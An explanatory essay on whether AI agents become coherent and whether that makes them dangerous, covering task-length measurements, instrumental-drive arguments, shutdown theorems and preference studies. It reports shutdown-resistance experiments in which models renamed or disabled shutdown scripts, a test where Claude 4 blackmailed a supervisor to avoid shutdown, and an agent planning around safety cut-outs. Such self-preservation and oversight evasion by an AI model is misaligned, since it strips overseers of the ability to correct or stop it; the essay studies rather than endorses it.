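An agent's chance of completing a task falls to one half at about 0.69/e steps, where e is the error rate per step. That is about 69 steps for an error rate of 1% and 693 steps for 0.1%.

If each of the purchasing assistant's 48 orders for the second building takes ten steps, the job has 480 steps. With an error rate of 1% per step, the assistant has a 0.8% chance of finishing the job without an error, and lowering the rate to 0.1% raises that chance to 62%.

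The assistant is much more likely to succeed if it can correct its errors. If it notices and undoes nine errors out of ten, an error rate of 1% does no more damage than one of 0.1%. It could also inspect each order before paying and start that order again if anything is wrong. About 90% of attempts at an order contain no error, so an order takes 1.1 attempts on average and the whole job takes about 530 steps. If the inspections are perfect, the job always succeeds. Without them, the assistant would need an average of about 125 attempts at the entire job to complete it without an error.

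Real inspections miss some mistakes. If they miss one bad order in ten, the chance of a flawless job drops to about 60%. Inspections also only help with mistakes that the assistant can still undo, so it has to spot the three-phase bandsaw while the shop will still take it back. An agent can recover from many mistakes as long as it remembers the requirements they violate. The assistant can only recognise the bandsaw as a mistake if it remembers the rule about single-phase power from the first day.

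### From consistent steps to useful results

*Agency and Coherence*, a short and avowedly speculative essay on LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that steps which are merely consistent with one another can add up to something effective. If so, an agent wouldn't have to compare every step with its final goal. When someone does a long piece of arithmetic correctly, the result is still true and still about numbers, although the person never compares each line with all the numbers there are. Each line only has to follow from earlier ones. Yudkowsky likens the steps to the photons in a laser, which all travel in the same direction although no mechanism enforces this at every point.

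He thinks training can have a similar effect on an agent's choices. Training that penalises losing trades like Alice's with the apples and oranges pushes the habits behind those trades towards a common rate of exchange, even if nothing inside the agent calculates a utility.

This explains how an agent could avoid waste without a central supervisor, but not how it makes progress toward its goal. A person can derive true statements about numbers all afternoon without getting closer to the proof they wanted. Which steps someone compares also matters, as the plywood loop showed.

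*Agency and Coherence* also argues that selection can favor coherence. It describes a population of self-copying creatures with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some creatures' reflexes lead them in a circle, which wastes effort. Others reach a situation by a roundabout route when a more reliable one was available. A few happen to have reflexes that never undo one another, and these creatures reach a given situation more reliably. If that situation helps them reproduce, their descendants become more common.

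The pressure toward coherence increases once coherent agents exist. In a world of lifeless matter, a creature with circular reflexes loses only when chance triggers the cycle. Another agent can trigger it deliberately and keep what the creature loses, as the trader does in a money pump. The essay notes that AI models mostly train alone and so face the weaker pressure that comes from chance, but it predicts that even this will add up over enough training.

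The argument is a thought experiment with no simulation to support it. Selection also removes only conflicts that cause harm in situations that occur, so two reflexes that clash once in a thousand generations could both persist for a long time.

A commenter under the essay objected that coherence may slow an agent down. Suppose one agent never errs and takes 1 unit of time per step, while another errs on 1% of steps but takes only 0.99 units. In a race, the second agent wins whenever it makes no errors, which happens more than half the time for tasks of up to 68 steps. But this result depends on treating the task as a race. If both agents work through a queue of tasks and the second discovers its failures only at the end of each task, it completes fewer tasks per hour than the first when each task has at least two steps. The faster agent does better if its mistakes do little harm or it can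 notice them early.

### Does the mind have to be coherent, or only the process?

1a3orn doubts that making AI more capable will make it more coherent. Someone who wants to get things done earns money, befriends powerful people and takes courses. Someone who wants to become more coherent goes for long walks to reflect on what they have really wanted over the years, or tries very different things to see if they like them. These activities compete for time, and people who try to reconcile all their drives can spend a lifetime on it and accomplish little else. More generally, 1a3orn argues, capability is mostly knowledge of the world, whereas coherence requires an agent to know and modify itself, and any agent with limited computing power has to trade one off against the other.

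The way minds learn also makes coherence harder to achieve. Children and language models both acquire a huge number of tangled habits from others long before they can reflect on any of them, and by then even they find the habits hard to understand.

Thane Ruthenis replied that tasks require coherence, so this looks for it in the wrong place. A complicated task takes many actions, perhaps in several fields and over a long time, and whatever carries it out has to keep directing them all toward the same result. The longer and more varied the task, the more the process carrying it out resembles an agent whose goal is the task. Ruthenis also claimed, more speculatively, that the parts of a mind that plan ahead will tend to gain control over the parts that don't, so a capable mind will eventually make itself coherent.

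1a3orn largely accepted the point about tasks but rejected the one about minds. In 1a3orn's view, how a mind develops depends mostly on its data and surroundings, which might reward short-sighted habits. The other parts of the mind could even work together against a part with long-term plans.

The purchasing assistant's steady progress through 48 orders depends on the notes, the inspections and the budget as well as the model. If someone deletes the notes, the progress stops, even though the model hasn't changed. So the steadiness of the whole system can differ from that of the model. But the two become harder to separate as the model takes over more of the work. When a model writes its own notes and decides what to inspect, its dispositions have to supply more of the steadiness, at least until the job is done.

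A better test is whether a model keeps any aim from one job to the next. One participant in the debate thought that current models mostly don't, since a model that liked completing tasks would try to get more of them, and models don't do that. Another disagreed, citing experiments in which following instructions could not fully explain the behavior of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second participant also expected models trained on tasks lasting weeks to develop longer-term tendencies, because such tasks require them.

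Tasks may also require some kinds of coherence and not others. An AI employed on a long project needs to stick to the project and resist strangers who try to talk it into emptying a bank account. It doesn't need to be able to hide something consistently under every kind of questioning. A researcher in the debate described training a model to deny that it knows certain facts, such as who won an election, and then trying to get it to reveal them. The researcher guessed that this would stay fairly easy and saw no reason for smarter models to be much better at keeping the secret.

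The pseudonymous DragonGod makes a more sweeping case against coherent minds in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*. A strongly coherent system has final goals that never change, and its decisions are well described as maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod argues that no known animal, including humans, is strongly coherent, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce a system that is. For example, mammals value play and friendship for their own sake, although evolution presumably favoured these only because they helped mammals survive and breed. So selection for one objective gave mammals many values, whose influence on decisions varies with context. DragonGod labels these arguments low-confidence speculation.

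This is compatible with what Ruthenis describes. DragonGod grants that agents with many values can still avoid plainly wasteful choices. Some commenters argued that agents with messy values might build strongly coherent systems on purpose. Humans are already trying to build new kinds of AI, and someone could put a mind inside a loop that scores plans against a fixed goal. DragonGod answered that people only know how to produce sophisticated minds through training and similar searches, which don't yield utility maximisers. That may be true now, but it is a weak reason to think nobody will ever learn how to build one.

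### How long are the tasks that agents can complete?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The team timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave AI agents the same tasks and fitted a curve to the agents' success rates. At the time, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

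Ruthenis interpreted METR's time horizon as a measure of coherence. It partly works as one, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes work that splits into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But the horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours and with fewer actions than a person would need. METR also tests each model together with software that gives it tools and manages the run. Its figures therefore describe the process that the model and software carry out together, and a long horizon is compatible with any view about the model's mind.

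Horizons have grown so quickly that METR has trouble measuring them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, only 31 took 8 hours or more, and it had timed people on just 5 of those.

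The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work called for judgment. For instance, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs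 useful.

A 50% chance of success is not enough for most jobs. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR (2026) uses a slightly different curve, in which the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the 12-hour model would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

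But the data don't fit a constant error rate very well. A constant rate implies that all tasks of the same length are equally risky, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results only on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

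OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeeded at real internal work. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If errors occurred at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the probability of success, so 46% on the shorter tasks would mean about 21% on the longer ones, well below the actual 35%. A likely explanation is that the agents can't do some tasks at any length but recover from most of their mistakes on others. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

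The constant rate fits short tasks no better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer. The gap is partly because METR's human times come from people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project would often be much faster. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also quotes METR's acknowledgement that few of its tasks are punishing and none involve other agents. An agent that recovers well from mistakes on such tasks may do badly where a wrong payment cannot be reversed.

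### How runs go wrong

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, tests endurance more directly. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It has to order stock, set prices and keep the machine filled. No single step is hard, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

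Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it sold nothing and ended up with $476. It assumed a delivery had arrived before it had, failed to restock the machine, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. Every model had some runs that broke down, and the breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's memory filled up. Today's models are far stronger, and Andon Labs has since made a harder version that lasts a simulated year, but the early results show how misleading an average can be when an agent sometimes fails completely.

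Wilson Y. Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines what separates successful runs from failed ones. It uses data from Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and technical tasks that take about 20 rounds of tool use on average. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with complete data, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed results. The mixed pairs involve the same model attempting the same task, so neither ability nor difficulty can explain why some runs succeeded and others failed.

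For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's score was the number of tools it shared with this list, divided by the number of different tools in the run and the list combined. If the list has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, the run scores 3/5, or 0.6. In the mixed group, successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed ones. Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a success rate about 5 percentage points higher.

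Halfway through, the successful and failed runs still had statistically indistinguishable scores, and a small difference appeared only at the three-quarter mark. Calls to unusual tools also came in clusters. After one such call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. Hägele and colleagues found a related pattern, in which variance makes up a larger share of a model's error the longer the model reasons and acts.

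The evidence is too weak to support Lee's claim that the drift causes failure. An agent that has run into trouble for some other reason will probably start trying unusual tools, which would produce the same late divergence. Lee concedes that the data can't rule out a hidden difference between runs that affects both the tools and the outcome. The link between unusual tools and failure was also stronger on shorter tasks, whereas a theory of errors that build up over time would predict a stronger link on longer ones. Lee suggests this is because longer tasks give agents more chances to recover.

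Lee also proposes checking each run at the three-quarter mark and restarting the third that have strayed furthest from the usual tools. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs from 44.9% to 53.7%, assuming they then follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. Nobody had tried it at the time of the estimate. Runs in the mixed group succeed about 49% of the time anyway, so a second attempt alone might account for half of the gain.

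## Why would a coherent agent be more dangerous?

A coherent agent with a harmful goal is more dangerous because its actions contribute to the same harm instead of cancelling each other out. The argument that advanced AI will be like this has several premises, and only some depend on coherence. Some critics also think a sufficiently competent agent could do enormous harm without much coherence.

### The premises of the argument

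In outline, the argument runs:

1. An advanced AI agent has a goal that its makers did not intend.
2. It pursues that goal across many situations and over a long time.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, continued operation and freedom from correction.
4. So the agent gathers resources, avoids shutdown and resists changes to its goal, and the harm to people accumulates.

An agent needs little coherence to have an unintended goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (one the agent pursues for its own sake). For example, an extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom's claim is about which agents are possible, not which ones developers will build.

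Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to fill that gap in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can train an AI to behave well without giving it the drives they intended, and that the difference will show once the AI has more power than it had in training. AI Frontiers' summary of the book gives the example of an AI that discovers it can best fulfil its goal by drugging people so that they express happiness.

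Coherence matters most for the premise about sustained pursuit. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles, adapts and stays focused. This requires long-task coherence and enough unity of purpose that the agent's parts don't undo each other's work. It requires little cross-sample consistency, because an agent can try a different route to the same end each time.

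The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro brought preference coherence into the argument early on. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes tendencies that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteract them. He explained the role of coherence in a talk on the paper. Competitors pressure an agent to fix only the inconsistencies they already exploit, whereas an AI that redesigns itself would look for every possible weakness and fix those it had the resources to fix. Omohundro adds that a system is often irrational as a whole because two parts of it conflict even though each is rational on its own terms, as in the plywood loop.

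The theorems of rational choice don't guarantee any of this, as Thornley's and Shah's objections showed. But an agent could have gaps in its preferences and still be steady enough to be dangerous.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains why an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources and survive. It uses the example of a robot that cares only about winning chess games against good players. The robot can't win any games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop them. It would also resist an engineer who tried to make it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. It even has a reason to rob banks, because the money would pay for chess books and tutors.

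Bostrom is more guarded, arguing that an agent whose goal extends into the future has some reason to survive and keep its present final goals, but with exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals so that others can trust its promises. A program that can copy itself may also have very little reason to preserve any particular copy. Omohundro likewise accepts, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), that the drives don't apply to an agent whose goal is to turn itself off, though he considers such goals irrelevant to most real systems.

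### From useful to likely

Money helps with most goals, even if the agent is very bad at saving. The claim that an agent will do what would help it needs more support. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that an agent may have many goals, and that what helps with one may get in the way of another.

Suppose the purchasing assistant has two goals, to find low prices and to respect the workshop's wishes. Staying in operation helps it find low prices, but once the manager asks it to stop, staying in operation conflicts with the second goal. If the assistant gives that goal enough weight, it shuts down. Coherence makes the agent safer in this case, because the more consistently it weighs its goals, the more reliably it shuts down when asked.

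Thorstad also says an argument that AI threatens human extinction has to show more than a general dislike of being shut down. It has to show that the agent would resist shutdown even when its actions would lead to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals it might have. An assistant that wants to furnish schools, for example, couldn't do so if the schools were destroyed. A machine that only wants to count sand wouldn't have this reason to avoid catastrophe, so the argument depends on the agent's goals and how much weight each has.

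Two mathematical results are meant to hold regardless of the details of an agent's goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent in a situation unlike anything in its training. It can shut down or move to other states, including some that it can return to again and again. They start with any reward function (an assignment of rewards to states) for which shutting down is best, and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of the states the agent can return to. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutting down is then no longer best. With ten such states, each reward function for which shutting down is best has ten counterparts for which it isn't. If all of these reward functions are equally likely, the agent shuts down at most one time in eleven.

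Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because it implies that training has no influence on behaviour in new situations. An AI that had learned not to steal garden snakes would then be as likely as not to steal an albino one. This objection seems right, since models generalise from their training, though imperfectly. The result still shows what could happen if an agent learned nothing about shutdown from training.

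Elliott Thornley's theorem relies on coherence more directly. It concerns an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares about tampering with the button only because of what happens as a result. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

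Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when somebody asks. People also seldom demand an emergency stop for no reason, so an agent that cared about the outcome would take the request as a sign that carrying on might be disastrous. An agent with no interest in what people want would ignore both the request and what it implies. Thorstad argues that those who expect such an agent need to defend that assumption, and that showing an AI won't always do what we want is far from enough.

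### How small steps add up

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, each of which moves the world one unit in some direction. The world ends up 10,000 units from where it started if the actions all go in the same direction, but typically only about 100 units away if their directions are random.

The second figure comes from the squared distance from the start. That squared distance is the sum of the squared lengths of the steps, which is 10,000, plus a contribution from every pair of different steps. The contribution is positive if the two steps point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. For random steps these contributions average zero, so the squared distance averages 10,000, and its square root is 100. N steps in one direction end N units from the start, while N random steps typically end about √N units away.

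An agent's actions can accumulate even if it is far from perfectly coherent. If it moves forwards 55% of the time and backwards 45%, it will be about 1,000 units ahead after 10,000 steps, ten times as far as chance alone would typically take it. An average drift of c units per step overtakes the random wandering after about 1/c² steps, which is 100 steps for a drift of 0.1 and 10,000 steps for a drift of 0.01. So an agent that runs for years, or many copies that each run briefly, could cause steady harm through a tendency too slight to notice in a few dozen actions.

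Harmful steps often can't cancel out, although the picture assumes they can. If an agent wrongly denies one patient a drug and wrongly gives it to another, it harms both. A single action can also cause a disaster that later actions can't undo. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, an agent that takes 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one such disaster, even if its other actions cancel out.

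*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes an example from the blog post that accompanied the "Hot Mess" study. An AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The post compares such failures to industrial accidents and accepts that they can do serious harm.

Accidents are easier to guard against than deliberate harm. A distracted operator doesn't disable the alarm on purpose, so automatic cut-outs and a second signature on risky decisions should catch many accidents. An agent that anticipates obstacles would plan for the cut-outs and perhaps forge the signature. This is a good reason to worry more about a coherent agent than about an equally capable incoherent one, even when a single action could do all the harm.

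### Competence without much coherence

But the two agents may not be equally capable. A commenter under the same post suggested that a more intelligent but less coherent agent could still permanently disempower the other. The commenter also offered the hypothesis that small gains in intelligence might often make up for large losses in coherence.

Another commenter thought that, to be dangerous, an AI only needs opinions about what the world should be like. If you live next to an anthill and are more capable than the colony, the ants' preferences won't matter for long. The commenter also doubted that a capable mind's projects need to serve any grand purpose, because people happily take up new interests that don't fit with their old ones.

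A growing town works in much the same way. One person builds a bakery, another a car park and a third a tennis club. They have no common plan and don't want to harm the newts in the local pond, but every project needs land, and eventually someone drains the pond. Like the random steps, the projects go in different directions but share a slight drift towards using up land. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares similarly says that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect.

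So a set of goals can be harmful without being simple or unified. Some coherence is still necessary, because the pond survives if nobody finishes a building. One defender of the "Hot Mess" study described an AI that chooses a goal at random and then pursues it. If it keeps losing track of what it was doing the day before, it is liable to keep changing goals and accomplish little despite its abilities. The town's builders avoid this because each sticks with one building until it is done. Each project requires coherence over a long task, but the projects don't have to fit together.

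Yudkowsky and Soares also think the danger depends on how hard an AI tries. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* observes that lazy people are in one way very safe, because they don't make the effort it takes to become a tyrant. An agent could pursue one modest goal with perfect consistency and then stop. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this is an easy solution, because it looks hard to build an AI that is extremely smart but too lazy to reshape the world. They also think developers don't know how to robustly give an AI any disposition, including laziness.

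### Do models resist shutdown?

Experiments on shutdown seem to test the argument directly, since avoiding shutdown is one of the behaviours it predicts. Thorstad describes the most comprehensive experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the research group Palisade. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

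The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Telling it that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced its resistance to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). In their version of the experiment, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so shutting down early meant failing the task. They counted a model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately after the warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 7% of 1,000 runs when its instructions didn't mention shutdown, and in 84% when its instructions told it in advance to comply.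 When it didn't comply despite that instruction, it sometimes renamed the shutdown script or tried to remove the script's permission to run.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told the model that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that it should keep running the command. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini in over 500 runs. However, even 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Some of Palisade's clarified instructions also worked less well when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them.

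When the shutdown request came after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied every time. Models with a strong, stable goal of self-preservation should have resisted then too, so this is good evidence that these models don't have one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible.

The models may have resisted shutdown only because it would have stopped them from finishing their tasks. Palisade's researchers agree that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour. Such a drive requires some coherence over long tasks, but the particular goal comes from the instructions and need not last beyond the task.

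Gemini may also have misunderstood the situation. In a third of the non-compliant runs without advance instructions, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Advance instructions to comply led to far fewer non-compliant runs, but the reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's team compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume that the real puzzle was to get the key anyway. If Gemini made a similar assumption, its behaviour is very weak evidence of what it would do when it took a shutdown to be real.

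A commenter on the write-up argued that the lack of a stable goal was not very reassuring, because a model with a different goal in every session could still work out each time that shutdown would get in the way. It could reach other convergent goals, such as acquiring power, in the same way. One of the investigators replied that this point was central to their view. They argued that if people can set each session's goal in plain language, people can also add a rule that overrides it, such as never doing anything the model's creators would disapprove of if they fully understood it. That rule might not work on a model whose own goal persisted across sessions.

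The commenter's scenario is like the town, with sessions in place of builders. Each session has its own aim, and the drift comes from what is useful for all of those aims. Whether the investigator's rule would stop the drift depends on whether it covers harmful shortcuts that nobody thought to mention. The commenter expected that an instruction about shutdown wouldn't prevent a model from, say, reporting its user to the government.

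Other experiments are harder to attribute to unclear instructions. In a test by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, models in these experiments sometimes resorted to blackmail because of the threat of replacement alone, and explicit safety warnings didn't reliably stop them. This behaviour fits a preference for survival better than the maths problems do, but it still comes from one contrived situation. To show a stable goal, researchers would need to find the same model pursuing it in unrelated tasks, preferably including some where doing so made it worse at its assigned job.

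Another commenter on the Google DeepMind write-up suggested fine-tuning a model to have a goal, so that the conflict with shutdown would not come from its instructions. The team expected the model to resist shutdown more strongly in that case.

### Removing the preference for staying on

Thornley proposes leaving one kind of gap in agents' preferences so that they don't resist being switched off. Such an agent would have preferences between futures of the same length but none between futures of different lengths, so it would have no reason to prolong its own operation.

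Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave like this in small grid worlds, as Thorstad describes. The agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. Training rewarded them for making each possible length equally likely, and for collecting as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button for the long game and gets 100. An agent trained in the new way presses it half the time and averages 50.5, yet still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares its result only with the best possible one for a game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. If the purchasing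 assistant had to renew its own session to complete its 48 orders, an assistant trained in this way might do so only half the time, and someone at the workshop would have to keep it running.

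## Do language models have coherent preferences?

Capable language models have coherent preferences in a limited sense. When a model chooses between many pairs of outcomes, a single ranking predicts most of its choices. But the finer details of the ranking depend on how the question is asked and what the model is doing at the time. There is also little evidence so far that models work harder for the outcomes they rank highest.

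### Fitting a utility function to a model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". The order of the options can affect a model's choice, so they also asked each question with the options swapped and combined the answers. If a model picks the kayak in 7 of 10 answers, the estimated probability that it prefers the kayak is 70%.

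A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, turns these probabilities into utilities. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a fixed average from one question to the next. If outcome x has an average utility of μx and a variance of σx², and likewise for y, then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1 and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the averages were equal, it would choose x half the time.

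A program then searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the model's answers. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would be expensive, so Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection and fitted a first set of utilities. They then asked about pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had appeared in few questions, and fitted the utilities again.

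Even random answers have some best-fitting utilities, so the researchers tested the utilities on pairs that the program hadn't used to fit them. They predicted that the model would choose the outcome with the higher average utility and counted how often it did. A model that answered at random would match about half of these predictions.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 23 models and found that the utilities' predictive accuracy rose steadily with model scale. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, also became rarer. Random choices among three outcomes would be circular 25% of the time, but the largest models' choices were circular less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. The fitted utilities changed little when the researchers translated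 the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The most troubling results were about the exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b closely matched the model's utility for saving N people there. Setting two countries' curves equal gives the number of people in one country that the model treats as equivalent to one person in the other. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives were equivalent to one Japanese life.

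This sounds like a strong preference between nationalities, but it could also come from weak sensitivity to the number of people saved. If two curves have the same slope a and one is higher by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), which is ten to one when d is 2.3 times a. A small difference between countries can therefore produce a large exchange rate if the model barely distinguishes between saving one person and saving ten.

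### Changing the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o ranked countries only because it had to choose. They asked it about every pair of 11 countries, in both orders and three times each. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others.

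One explanation is that GPT-4o is indifferent. If it can't decline to name a country, weak cues such as associations with the countries' names might decide its answer, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues suggest in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026). But the neutral answers could also be a diplomatic habit from training. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, though it does undermine Mazeika and colleagues' description of these rankings as "deeply ingrained biases". A forced choice also can't reveal gaps in a model's preferences, because a model with a gap still has to pick something.

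In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi and colleagues kept the forced choice but edited the options. Their test used 100 outcomes from the same collection, each in seven increasingly good versions. Models chose between these versions and 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed on an alternative if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 set-ups, some of which let the model reason first, pass rates averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%.

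When the models had to choose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But when each version was compared with something else, such as a statement about the economy, the same model might choose the better version less often than the worse one.

The test is strict because a single dip in the six steps between the seven versions means failure. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of them had no dip. The test is also lenient, because a model passes if the edits don't change its choices at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its choices changed notably little from one version to the next.

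Larger models didn't clearly do better. Without reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, so the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the options the same but varied the task. Five models made over 1.2 million choices, either in answer to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models ranked 15 countries on six traits, including which had "better vibes" and which was more democratic. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the rankings from every pair of settings. Of these 300 comparisons, 37% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly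 5% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, and the smallest model was the least.

The shifts were much larger than those from rewording the question. Compared with its own average, each of the five models was more favourable to poorer countries when it wrote video scripts and more favourable to richer ones when it answered the bare question.

In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same when the task changed, but the order within categories often changed. Exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. They are especially sensitive to small changes in utility because they depend exponentially on utility differences. In the formula above, changing the gap between two curves by only 0.9a changes the rate by a factor of about 2.5.

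A model writing a video script may be choosing what suits the script rather than expressing its own values. If so, different choices in another task needn't mean that its values have changed. But the same doubt applies to the bare question, where the model may just be giving the kind of answer that suits the question.

### Preferred outcomes as rewards

People often work harder for something they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models do the same by offering models the outcomes they preferred as prizes for good writing.

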